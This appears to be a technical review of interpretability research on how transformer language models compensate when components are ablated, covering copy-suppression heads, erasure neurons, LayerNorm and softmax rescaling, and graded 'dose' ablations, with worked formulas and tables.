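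Ablating one head did not give a cleaner relationship between direct effect and loss than ablating an entire layer, although Rushing and Nanda had suspected it would because removing a layer seemed too drastic. Smaller ablations may still be better at detecting whether repair occurs. In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) trained small transformers on two kinds of artificial sequence, only one of which had a hidden variable linking its segments. Head ablations produced clear compensation in the models trained on linked segments and almost none in the others. Layer ablations produced a weaker difference, which was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers suggest that removing a layer removes several heads with the same function, whose downstream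 effects may partly cancel.

### Newer model families

*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, a later paper, reports compensating responses in four more recent models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. It attributes these responses to connections that are already active before any ablation.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, studied layers in models with nothing ablated. On about 100,000 tokens of text, they measured the cosine similarity (1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular, −1 for opposite) between the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed the one before it. Layers further apart did not generally oppose each other. MLPs appeared to do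 most of the reversing.

The researchers then scaled one layer's contribution up or down before it reached the next layer. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more, and reducing it made the next layer oppose it less, in a nearly linear relationship. When they ablated the contribution by removing it entirely, the next layer's output in some cases pointed in the same direction as the missing vector. This was most pronounced in early layers.

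This resembles the reduced erasure in Chinchilla, but the two may have different causes. Patrawala and colleagues compared whole vectors and did not measure the effect on the predicted token's logit. They found the pattern mostly in the first two thirds of each network, whereas the erasing MLPs in Chinchilla were mainly in late layers. Two model families, one of them GPT-2, did not show the pattern, yet GPT-2 small clearly compensates in the IOI task, so reversal by the next layer cannot account for all compensation.

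Compensation also changes during training. Rohweder and colleagues ablated each layer of OLMo-1B, an open language model, at successive stages of its training and checked whether the next layer became more influential. This happened in the deeper layers early in training and was concentrated in the middle layers later. Because they checked only the layer right after the ablated one, their method would have missed layer 20's response to the loss of layer 18 in Chinchilla.

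### Repair and model size

Gupta and colleagues published the most systematic comparison across model sizes in November 2026. They studied the IOI task in six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. Ablating a fixed number of heads removes more direct effect from some models than from others, so they chose ablations for each model with the aim of removing about 0.86 logits. They tested these ablations on 2,000 new prompts. The share repaired in the table below is self-repair divided by the direct effect removed.

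| Parameters | Direct effect removed | Fall in logit difference | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

A negative fall means the model favoured the correct name more strongly after the ablation. This happened in the three smallest models, where an ablation study would have made the heads look useless or slightly harmful. The three largest models repaired less than half of the loss. The main change came between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, and the two largest models differed little.

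The share repaired also depends on how much the ablation removes. When Gupta and colleagues instead ablated the ten strongest retrieval heads in each model, which removed 1.3 to 3.7 logits, repair fell from about 80% in the smallest model to about 29% in the largest. They found a similar trend when they damaged the heads by storing their weights at 4-bit precision. In Pythia, the share of the loss that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest. In OPT, a model family from Meta, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion.

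Pythia-6.9B is about the same size as the Chinchilla model, but it repaired 32% of the loss, while Chinchilla's middle layers repaired about 70%. The experiments differ too much for these results to contradict each other. Gupta and colleagues removed selected heads at every position in the sentence, while McGrath and colleagues replaced a whole layer at the last position only. They also used different tasks and scores. A response that raises the logits of both names equally would count as repair in a single logit but not in a logit difference. Size alone therefore does not determine how much a model repairs, and the decline in Pythia and OPT has been measured on one task, with one trained model at each size.

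Components in a large model can still respond to an ablation even when net repair is weak. In Pythia-12B, the remaining attention heads (apart from the suppressing ones) together added only 0.07 logits after the ablation. But when the researchers froze 34 heads that had responded positively, the loss grew by 0.30 logits. Other heads may have changed in the opposite direction and cancelled much of the benefit.

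Even the small models reached full repair in different ways. In Pythia-410M, heads that normally suppress the correct name contributed 0.58 of the 0.86 logits repaired by suppressing it less after the ablation. In Pythia-1B, those heads made almost no difference, and other attention heads added 1.11 logits, more than the ablation had removed. One head accounted for at least 90% of Pythia-1B's positive attention response on the prompts that the researchers used to select responding heads.

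## Suppressing heads and neurons that relax when their target is removed

Some compensation happens without any component taking over the lost function. If a later component was cancelling part of an earlier component's output, it subtracts less once a researcher ablates the earlier one. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, because the ablation removes the erasure as well as the output that was being erased.

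In their example, an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later component that responds to it adds $-0.7x$, so the two together contribute $0.3x$. Zero-ablating the early component removes its $x$. If the later component's contribution then drops to zero as well, the logit falls by only $0.3x$, and

$$\text{self-repair} = -0.3x - (-x) = 0.7x$$

By this measure the model has repaired 70% of the loss, although no component supplies any of the missing $x$. The ablation correctly measures the early component's net influence, as it does with McGrath and colleagues' toy erasure function.

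Anti-erasure requires the later component to respond to the earlier one. If a third component further upstream drives both, the later component still contributes $-0.7x$ after the early one is ablated, and the logit falls by the full $x$. A negative direct effect alone therefore doesn't show that a component will relax. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* uses the term "counterweight" for a component that opposes another and responds to it.

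### Copy suppression

The most thoroughly studied suppressing component is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name-mover heads in the IOI circuit. McDougall and colleagues studied it on OpenWebText, an open reproduction of GPT-2's training text, and concluded that its main role is copy suppression. This has three steps, which they illustrate with the prompt "All's fair in love and":

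1. Earlier components predict that the next token will be one that is already in the text, in this case "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends from the current position back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes other continuations, including "war", more probable.

Similarly, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the head lowers the score of a second "Adobe", and the correct continuation is "passwords".

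Copy suppression leads to anti-erasure. If a researcher ablates the components that predict "love", the head no longer has a prediction to respond to, so it attends less to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit for "love" less.

To find out how often the head works this way, the researchers sampled from the 5% of tokens where it helped the model most, which accounted for half of its total benefit. They counted a case as copy suppression if a word from the text was among the model's top ten predictions before head 10.7, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits it lowered most. Of the sampled cases, 80% met all three conditions.

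### Evidence from the weights

The head's weights suggest it can suppress almost any token. For every token in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would output if it attended only to that token. In 84.70% of cases, the token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

They then tested what the head attends to. They used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to stand for a residual stream that predicts that token, and compared it with the keys for all tokens in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the best match was the token's own key. The match was much weaker when they built the query from the token's input representation. This counts against the possibility that the head was simply matching similar vectors, which could arise because GPT-2 small uses one matrix both to represent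 input tokens and to score output tokens.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, they removed everything else the head does. They split its output into one vector for each earlier token it attended to, and kept only the vectors from the 5% of those tokens that the model most strongly predicted would come next. From each remaining vector they kept only the part that lowers the logit of its own token. They compared this with mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect:

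$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{mean ablation}}}$$

Here $\bar{D}$ is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved from the intact model's. The result was 76.9%.

This percentage depends on the measure. Copy suppression accounts for 82% of the head's net effect on the model's loss, but only 45% if increases and decreases in loss on different tokens cannot cancel. The procedure also preserves more than half of the effect of many other late heads, so a score of 76.9% is less distinctive than it seems, although no other head scored as high.

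A stricter test, which allowed the head's attention to depend only on how strongly the residual stream predicted each earlier token, preserved 25% of the effect. The figure rose to 61% when the researchers included related words, such as "prison" for "prisons", and fitted two adjustments for each token. The evidence about which logits the head lowers is therefore stronger than the evidence about what makes it attend to a token.

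### The 39% share of self-repair in the IOI task

In IOI sentences, copy suppression works against the correct answer. "Mary" is already in the text and the name movers predict it, so heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to "Mary" and lower its score. The reduction is not enough to change the model's answer. Ablating the name movers removes most of what triggers this suppression.

McDougall and colleagues measured the direct contribution of every later attention head to the logit difference before and after ablating the name movers. If head $c$ contributed $x_c$ before and $y_c$ after, its share of the repair is

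$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

where the sum covers all the later heads. Suppose a negative head moves from −1.0 to −0.4 and a backup head from 0.1 to 1.0, with no other changes. The negative head's share is then 0.6 out of 1.5, or 40%, even though it still lowers the correct name's score. In GPT-2 small, the shares of 10.7 and 11.10 add up to 39%. The denominator contains only changes in attention heads, so this is not a share of all self-repair, which also includes changes in MLP layers and normalisation.

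To check that the name movers were responsible, the researchers replaced what the negative heads received from them with the name movers' output on sentences containing three unrelated names. The negative heads then attended almost equally to "Mary" and "John", with a difference of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. The name movers' output therefore accounts for nearly all of the negative heads' extra attention to "Mary". However, the part of that output along the unembedding direction of "Mary" mattered slightly less to 10.7's attention than the rest, so the head responds to more than the predicted name.

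Relaxation alone cannot explain why 10.7 contributed positively to the logit difference in the original knockout, since a head that stops lowering "Mary" contributes at most zero. It may have started lowering "John" more than "Mary".

The 39% applies to one task in one model, and the share that Gupta and colleagues measured for suppressing heads varied widely between models.

### One negative head backing up another

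Negative heads can also compensate for each other. When 10.7 lowers a token's logit, 11.10 in the next layer suppresses the token less because it is now a weaker prediction. Ablating 10.7 leaves the prediction stronger, and 11.10 often suppresses it more. The logit then rises by less than 10.7 had lowered it, so ablating 10.7 alone understates how strongly it was suppressing the token.

McDougall and colleagues tested this by preserving head 10.7's direct contribution to the output while ablating its influence on later components. Head 11.10 then received no input from 10.7, so they expected both heads to suppress the same token too strongly. The model's loss rose about twice as much as when they left the connection between the two heads intact. To their surprise, though, preserving this connection made little difference to the KL divergence.

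### Copy suppression in other models

When the researchers applied their attention test to every head in GPT-2 Medium, the two that stood out were among the model's three most negative heads on the IOI task. They also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout and use separate matrices for input and output tokens. Copy suppression therefore requires neither dropout nor a shared matrix.

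The same heads tend to suppress other kinds of copying. When a sequence of random tokens repeats, an induction head predicts the token that followed last time, while an "anti-induction" head lowers that token's score. McDougall and colleagues found that heads with high anti-induction scores also tended to have high copy-suppression scores on the IOI task. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 ranked first on both. A head that appears specific to names may therefore suppress copying more generally.

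### Erasure neurons

McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers in Chinchilla erased less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons behind this kind of response by ablating head 10.11, which comes just before the final MLP layer in Pythia-160M. For each of the 2% of tokens where that layer repaired the most, they identified the neuron that contributed most to the repair. This neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole nearly always raised the logit, so measuring only its total contribution would have hidden the erasure.

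The researchers then ablated one late head in each of four models and ranked the neurons in the final MLP layer by how much of the head's direct effect they restored. They used the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. In Llama-7B, the top neuron of the layer's 11,008 restored at least 10% of the direct effect of head 30.8 on more than 40% of these tokens. They also observed informally that a few top neurons often accounted for most of the layer's repair.

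Ranking the neurons separately for each token makes the repair look more concentrated than it would for a fixed set of neurons. When thousands of neurons change, the largest helpful change can be substantial even if other neurons cancel much of it. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten best repairers on more than 16% of the tokens studied, though the same neurons often recurred within a prompt. Rushing and Nanda suggest that different neurons erase different kinds of prediction.

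This would fit the suppression neurons described in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), which lower the probabilities of sets of related tokens. These neurons appear at the very end of the network, and the paper proposes that they sharpen the model's prediction or make its confidence more accurate.

Anti-erasure by a few neurons leaves much of the response unexplained. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of final-layer neurons hardly change after an ablation, while the other 40% make small changes that largely cancel out but are considerable in total. In three of the four models, the top repairing neurons typically had negative direct effects before the ablation, as erasers would, but in Llama-7B only the top-ranked one did. The others may have been increasing their support for the correct token.

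### How much opposition a prediction contains

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured opposing contributions in 18 models, including 12 trained by other organisations that ranged from 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Oskin counted every MLP neuron separately and divided each attention head into channels. At the median, the contributions that lowered the predicted token's logit added up to seven times the net contribution of all these parts. At that ratio, if the net contribution is 1 logit, the supporting contributions add up to 8 and the opposing ones to 7.

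Most of this opposition doesn't seem to be aimed at particular tokens. Oskin compared pairs of passages that ended in the same four tokens but led the model to different confident predictions. If models specifically suppressed a losing candidate, opposition to it should have been unusually strong in the passage where it lost. In six models, it was about as strong as the opposition to another token in the model's top 50. Removing the eight parts of GPT-2 that most opposed a token raised the losing candidate's logit by 1.6 and the comparison token's by 1.8.

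In GPT-2, about half of the opposition also came from the average amount that each part adds at every position, whatever the text. This constant contribution should not shrink when a researcher ablates an earlier component, so the total opposition is a poor guide to how much anti-erasure an ablation will cause.

These results are compatible with copy suppression. Oskin did not select passages where the losing candidate was a repeated word, and a total over tens of thousands of parts could easily hide a targeted response from one or two heads.

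Oskin also found direct evidence of compensation in a model with GPT-2 small's architecture. Removing the 4, 16 or 64 parts that contributed most to the predicted token's logit lowered that logit by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their contributions. This shortfall combines all forms of compensation, including normalisation, so it doesn't measure how much came from anti-erasure.

### Why a model would suppress its own predictions

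One proposed reason is calibration, which means matching a model's confidence to how often it is right. Raising the probability of a token that is already almost certain barely reduces the training loss if the prediction is correct, but greatly increases it if the prediction is wrong. McDougall and colleagues found that most attention heads in GPT-2 small make the model more overconfident, while the negative heads reduce overconfidence. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 alone changed the model from slightly overconfident to underconfident.

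Some neurons that regulate confidence also respond to copying. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) examined "entropy neurons", which affect how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens. When the researchers disabled an induction head in GPT-2 small by forcing it to attend only to the first token, the average activation of one entropy neuron in the last layer fell significantly. If that neuron normally reduces confidence in copied predictions, disabling the head would also weaken that effect.

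Another proposed reason is that suppression corrects naive copying. Once a word has appeared in a text, it becomes more likely to appear again, so early heads may learn to copy words too often and later heads may learn to correct this. This would explain why head 10.7 rarely suppresses function words, whose chance of appearing depends little on whether they have appeared before. But function words also tend to have smaller unembedding vectors, which may make predictions of them less confident, so the calibration explanation also fits this evidence.

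McDougall and colleagues consider these explanations speculative and point out that a head may have formed for a reason other than its current use. They propose checking whether negative heads appear at the same time as copying during training.

### Copying and suppression during training

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied how the two develop in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. For a period early in training, all three models prefer the wrong name in the IOI task. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M scored the correct name above the repeated one in only 32% of sentences, even though its predictions on ordinary text were steadily improving. Nine other training runs of the same model also fell below 50%.

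The researchers traced part of the problem to heads that copy the repeated name. Replacing these heads' output at the last position with their average output on sentences with no repeated name improved the logit difference by 0.80 in Pythia-160M, 0.29 in Pythia-410M and 0.38 in Pythia-1B. When the researchers instead changed the name the heads read at its first mention, the heads' contribution shifted towards the new name, confirming that the heads were copying.

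At this stage, the head that later suppresses the repeated name was almost inactive. In Pythia-160M this is head 8.9, which developed as follows:

| Training step | Attention to the second "John" | Output in the direction that raises "John" |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.009 | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.34 |
| 143,000 (end of training) | 0.934 | −6.22 |

Dahiya and Blondin then copied each suppressing head's final parameters into the early version of its model. In Pythia-160M, this raised the average logit difference from −0.75 to 0.85. Across the three models, it closed 35% to 68% of the gap between the early and final logit differences. The suppressing head therefore accounts for a large part of the later improvement, but other changes matter too.

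In two separately trained GPT-2 models, information about repetition was also harmful early in training, when ablating the head that would later become the suppressing head had almost no effect. OLMo-1B showed a related reversal, in which information at the repeated name's second mention was slightly harmful early in training and essential by the end. The evidence that particular heads copy the name comes only from the three Pythia models.

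This order supports the idea that suppression develops to correct naive copying, but it is indirect evidence about GPT-2 small's negative heads. The suppressing heads in Pythia suppress the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, whereas 10.7 and 11.10 suppress the correct one. The training results also show when suppression appears but don't show whether these heads relax when a researcher ablates the copying heads.

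Dahiya and Blondin leave open why copying develops before suppression. Suppression may have no use until the model has learned to copy the repeated name, or the training data may favour learning to copy first. They suggest distinguishing these explanations by changing how copying develops during training and measuring the effect on suppression.

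## Compensation by LayerNorm and softmax

Some compensation comes from arithmetic alone, without any later head or neuron responding. When an ablation shrinks the residual stream, the final LayerNorm scales up what remains. Softmax has a similar effect inside attention heads, where the weights on different positions must add up to one, so lowering one weight raises the others.

### How normalisation offsets a loss

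LayerNorm, which GPT-2 and Pythia use, subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides the result by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. Every step except the division is linear, so researchers can fold the other steps into the neighbouring weight matrices. The divisor is the normalisation factor $S$, which is proportional to the vector's length after the subtraction. RMSNorm, which Llama models use, skips the subtraction but divides in much the same way, so it can compensate too.

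Rushing and Nanda derived the size of the effect for a head with nothing after it except the final normalisation. Let $r$ be the final residual stream and $w$ the unembedding direction of the correct token. Leaving out the constant $b_t$, which the division does not affect, the logit in the intact model is $w \cdot r / S$. The ablation changes the head's output by $\Delta c$ and the normalisation factor from $S$ to $S'$. The new logit is

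$$\text{logit}' = \frac{w \cdot (r + \Delta c)}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\frac{w \cdot r}{S} + \frac{w \cdot \Delta c}{S}\right) = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}\right)$$

The last step works because the direct effect uses the original factor $S$. Subtracting the original logit gives

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

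The first term is the rescaling of the model's original logit. The second is the head's lost contribution, which the new factor also rescales.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head has a direct effect of 0.5 and the ablation removes all of it. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × −0.5 = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Other ratios give quite different results for the same head:

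| $S/S'$ | Change in the logit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | −0.79 | −0.29 |
| 1.00 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1.02 | −0.21 | 0.29 |
| 1.04 | +0.08 | 0.58 |

In the last row, the correct token scores higher without the head, even though the head had been raising that token's score and no other component has changed.

Rearranging the formula shows what determines the repair:

$$\text{self-repair} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\left(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}\right)$$

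The bracket on the right is the logit that remains without the head. When it is large, the repair is large even if the head contributed little. A head with a direct effect of 0.05 and the same ratio of 1.02 would receive about 0.30 of repair, six times its direct effect. This is one reason self-repair as a percentage of the direct effect can reach absurd values.

Rescaling also affects logit differences, but by less, because the differences are usually smaller than the logits. For two tokens 10 logits apart, a ratio of 1.02 widens the gap by 0.2. For the average gap of 3.56 in the IOI task, the same ratio adds 0.07.

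### Why ablation usually shrinks the stream

LayerNorm compensates for an ablation in this way only if $S'$ is smaller than $S$. Rushing and Nanda suggest this is common because the outputs of different components are correlated. If a head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, removing it shortens the total, and a replacement from unrelated text is unlikely to point the same way. They therefore expect stronger compensation on tokens where the head has a large direct effect.

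Zero ablation can shrink the residual stream even when the head's output is perpendicular to the rest of the stream. Suppose the rest of the stream has length 10 and the head adds a perpendicular vector of length 2. The total length is $\sqrt{10^2 + 2^2}$, or about 10.2. Zeroing the head reduces it to 10, so the ratio of the original length to the ablated length is 1.02. Replacing the head's output with a different perpendicular vector of length 2 leaves the total length unchanged, so the ratio is 1. Resample ablation therefore avoids the part of the shrinkage that comes from adding one fewer vector.

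### Evidence from last-layer heads

Rushing and Nanda had expected heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all self-repair. They tested the effect of normalisation in Pythia-160M. In that model, as in Pythia-1B, only the final normalisation comes after the last layer's heads.

They ablated one of these heads, 11.2, over 1 million tokens of The Pile and examined the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio $S/S'$ was above one on 90.66% of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Most of the ratios they plotted were within a few percent of one, but the example above shows that a difference of this size is enough to matter.

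Zeroing another last-layer head in the same model sometimes raised the correct token's logit even when the head had a positive direct effect. Rushing and Nanda chose both heads because these heads showed the effect well, so the percentages may not be typical. In GPT-2 small, zeroing one last-layer head changed the normalisation factor much more than the other two ablation methods did, but for another head all three methods had similar effects.

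### The 30% estimate

To estimate how much normalisation contributes more generally, Rushing and Nanda split self-repair into three parts. They summed the changes in the direct effects of all later heads, did the same for all later MLP layers, and attributed the remainder to the final normalisation. They then divided this remainder by the ablated head's direct effect, again on the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest. This ratio averaged around 30% across many layers and models.

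They describe this figure as directional, meaning it is evidence of a substantial effect but not a precise measure of its size. The raw percentages were too extreme to average, so they clipped them to between 0% and 100%. An average of 30% could then mean that normalisation offsets 30% of the loss on every token, or that it offsets the whole loss on 30% of tokens and nothing on the rest. Setting negative values to zero also hides the cases in which normalisation made the loss worse, so fluctuations that averaged to zero would still produce a positive figure. Heads in the same layer also differed widely.

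The paper sometimes describes the result as 30% of self-repair, but its calculation supports only the claim that normalisation offsets 30% of a head's direct effect. If later changes offset 60% of that effect in total, normalisation accounts for half of the self-repair.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) calculated each GPT-2 small head's contribution to the correct logit twice on 1,000 text sequences, once with the original normalisation factor and once with the factor recomputed after subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream. The two results differed on average by 49% of the typical size of the recomputed effect.

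This difference is the self-repair in the formula above, for a zero ablation where no other component responds. However, the average ignores the sign of the difference, so it combines cases where rescaling offset the loss with cases where rescaling made it worse. The average shows that normalisation substantially changes measured effects, but not that it repairs half of them.

Baroni and colleagues also produced versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm by replacing the standard deviation with a fixed number in one normalisation step at a time, fine-tuning the model as they went. In their version of GPT-2 small, the difference was zero because there was no longer a factor to recompute. Across the four sizes of GPT-2, removing LayerNorm increased the loss on filtered text from The Pile by about 0.03 to 0.10.

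### Smaller effects in later experiments

Three studies from 2026 found a smaller role for normalisation. In the IOI ablations by Gupta and colleagues, normalisation restored between 0.01 and 0.12 of the roughly 0.8 logits removed from each Pythia model, and at most 0.21 logits in GPT-2 XL. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes to normalisation at most 4.5% of the compensating responses it checked. Gong and colleagues found that the IOI backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance when normalisation was held fixed.

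These results are compatible with the 30% estimate because the experiments measured different things. Gupta and colleagues scored the difference between the logits of two names, which averaged only 4 to 5 in the intact Pythia models, whereas Rushing and Nanda scored the whole logit of the correct token. The same change in $S$ restores less of a smaller score. Gupta and colleagues also used zero ablation, which tends to shrink the stream most, so the type of ablation is unlikely to explain their lower figures.

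*Every Ablation Is a Dose* replaced a signal with its opposite instead of deleting it, so the residual stream sometimes grew instead of shrinking. The paper warns that its result does not carry over to deletion. Gong and colleagues measured how much more important particular heads became, rather than how much of the total loss was offset by normalisation. Normalisation can contribute little to those heads' response and still rescale everything else in the stream.

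### Redistribution inside an attention head

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes another source of arithmetic compensation. An attention head scores each position by how well its key matches the query, and softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then averages the value vectors at those positions using these weights. If a researcher removes one score, softmax moves its weight to the remaining positions, especially those with high scores.

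Suppose a head reads from three positions, and the first two both contain the information that the answer is "Mary". For simplicity, each value is a single number, which is 1 if the position contains this information and 0 if it does not:

| Scores removed | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |
| First | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| First and second | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

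The head depends entirely on these two positions, but removing either attention score alone has no effect because softmax shifts the weight to the other position, which has a similar value. If the weight had moved to a position with different information, the output would have changed.

Softmax compensation affects different components from the repair of direct effects. For example, an earlier head may make a later head attend to "Mary" without writing anything useful to the logits itself. If ablating the earlier head lowers the score of only one of two positions that contain the same information, the later head's output hardly changes and the earlier head looks unimportant. The usual formula for self-repair may not measure this compensation.

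### Correcting the gradient

The same problem affects methods that estimate the effects of ablations without running each one. Edge attribution patching, for example, multiplies the change in a component's output by a gradient, the rate at which the logit responds to a very small change. It can therefore estimate the importance of every connection in a model at once.

Let $a_j$ be the attention score of position $j$, $s_j$ its weight and $g_j$ the rate at which the logit $z$ changes with that weight. The gradient for the score is

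$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

If all the positions with substantial weight affect the logit equally, the differences $g_j - g_k$ between them are zero. Only positions with very small weights contribute to the gradient, so it is close to zero. For weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and rates of 1, 1 and 0, the gradient for the first score is 0.49 × 0.02, or about 0.01, even though the logit responds strongly to the first weight.

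Edin and colleagues correct for this by recalculating the softmax at a temperature of 2, dividing the scores by 2 first, when they compute gradients. The model's ordinary predictions do not change. In the example, the weights become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, and the formula gives a gradient of about 0.04. The flatter weights give more influence to positions with different information, so the gradient better reflects what would happen if several scores changed together.

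They tested for this kind of compensation in seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They looked for influential attention patterns in which at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and similar effects on the logit. Every input contained such cases, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on the chosen thresholds and do not measure what share of attention is affected. There is more direct evidence from removing the two largest scores in these cases. Removing them together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each separately. The corrected gradients estimated this joint effect more accurately than ordinary gradients.

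The full method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), also treats the normalisation factor as constant and halves gradients where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. Without this halving, the method can count that input twice. On a circuit-finding benchmark covering four models, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the next-best method tested on every task and 0.93 for ordinary edge attribution patching. The score is the share of the full model's performance that circuits recover, averaged over circuits of different sizes.

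Scores above 1 mean the circuits outperform the full model, which is possible if they leave out components that lower the correct answer's score. The benchmark therefore rewards methods for excluding heads that suppress the correct answer. On a second measure, which rewards circuits for matching the full model instead of exceeding it, GIM only tied with the best earlier method.

The softmax correction probably accounts for a small part of the improvement. Edin and colleagues used GIM to rank input words by importance, removing one modification at a time. On one question-answering dataset, the score for Llama-3.2 1B fell from 0.69 to 0.68 without the softmax correction, to 0.45 without the halving and to 0.36 without the constant normalisation factor. Results varied between models, but removing the softmax correction usually changed the score less than letting the normalisation factor vary.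 The researchers acknowledge that the correction assumes all the interacting scores change together, which may be wrong for a particular ablation.

### Controlling for arithmetic compensation

Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing LayerNorm. Mean and resample ablation usually change the size of the residual stream less than zero ablation does, but the ratio was still above one on most of the tokens Rushing and Nanda examined. Freezing, which reuses the normalisation factors from the intact run, is more thorough. Freezing only the final factor stops the ablation from rescaling the logits, and freezing the factors in earlier layers also stops it from rescaling the inputs to later heads and MLPs.

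Freezing the normalisation factors is appropriate for measuring how other components respond to an ablation. It is less appropriate for predicting how a model would perform with a component permanently removed, because that model would recompute the factors. Comparing results with and without freezing separates the other components' response from the effect of recomputing the factors.

Neither recommendation prevents softmax from redistributing attention. Freezing the attention weights would, but then a component that works by changing those weights would appear to do nothing. Researchers can avoid this problem by removing together the scores of positions with similar information, if they can identify those positions.

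## Whether compensation is switched on or already present

A backup head may always respond to the name movers, contributing less when their output is strong and more when it is weak. If so, ablating the name movers only reveals this existing response, even though the head appears to detect a failure and turn on when it starts to supply "Mary".

The weights are fixed, so each component computes the same function of its input before and after an ablation, and neither account requires it to detect that one has happened. The accounts differ in the shape they give that function. A switch stays at its resting value until the earlier signal falls below some level, whereas a proportional response shifts slightly with every change in the signal.

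Suppose a later head contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.4 to the correct logit after an ablation. Both kinds of response could produce this result:

| Earlier signal remaining | Switch | Proportional response |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.2 |
| 25% | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0% | 0.4 | 0.4 |

An ordinary ablation study measures only the first and last rows, where the two columns agree. A researcher has to weaken the signal in steps to see where the columns differ.

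### A scale for partial ablation

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) applies this test to four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged whether statements were true or false. The researchers paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted, such as "The Louvre is in Paris" and "The Louvre is in Rome". For each model, they kept only the pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs. The score was the average logit of the right answer's spellings ("True", "true" and so on) minus the average logit of the wrong answer's spellings.

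The researchers searched each model's weights for parts that raise or lower the scores of words about truth and falsity. Most of these parts were single MLP neurons, and the rest were pieces of attention heads or MLP layers. One neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models formed a group the researchers call the core. Replacing the core's activation with its activation from the paired statement reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 53% to 57%. This replacement removes the original signal and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer, so removing the signal alone would probably have a smaller effect.

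To weaken the core in steps, the researchers defined a dose, $\lambda$. Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement, $a'$ its activation on the paired statement, $m$ the average of the two and $\Delta = a' - a$. At dose $\lambda$ the neuron's activation is

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

If the activation is 4 on a true statement and −2 on its false partner, then $m$ is 1 and $\Delta$ is −6. On the true statement, a dose of +1 gives 4, which leaves the model unchanged. A dose of 0 gives 1, which carries no information about which statement is the input. A dose of −1 gives −2, the opposite signal, because that is the activation on the false statement. The experiments also used doses of −3, −5 and −7, which exaggerate the opposite signal beyond either natural value.

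### Counterweights and relays

At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later component contributed to the right answer. They ran the model with the core at that dose, then ran it again with the later component's activation replaced by its value from a run on the paired statement with the core at the same dose. The fall in the score is the component's contribution, $E$. It includes effects that pass through other components, so it can detect compensation that a measure of direct effects would miss.

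The paper proposes that the contribution follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

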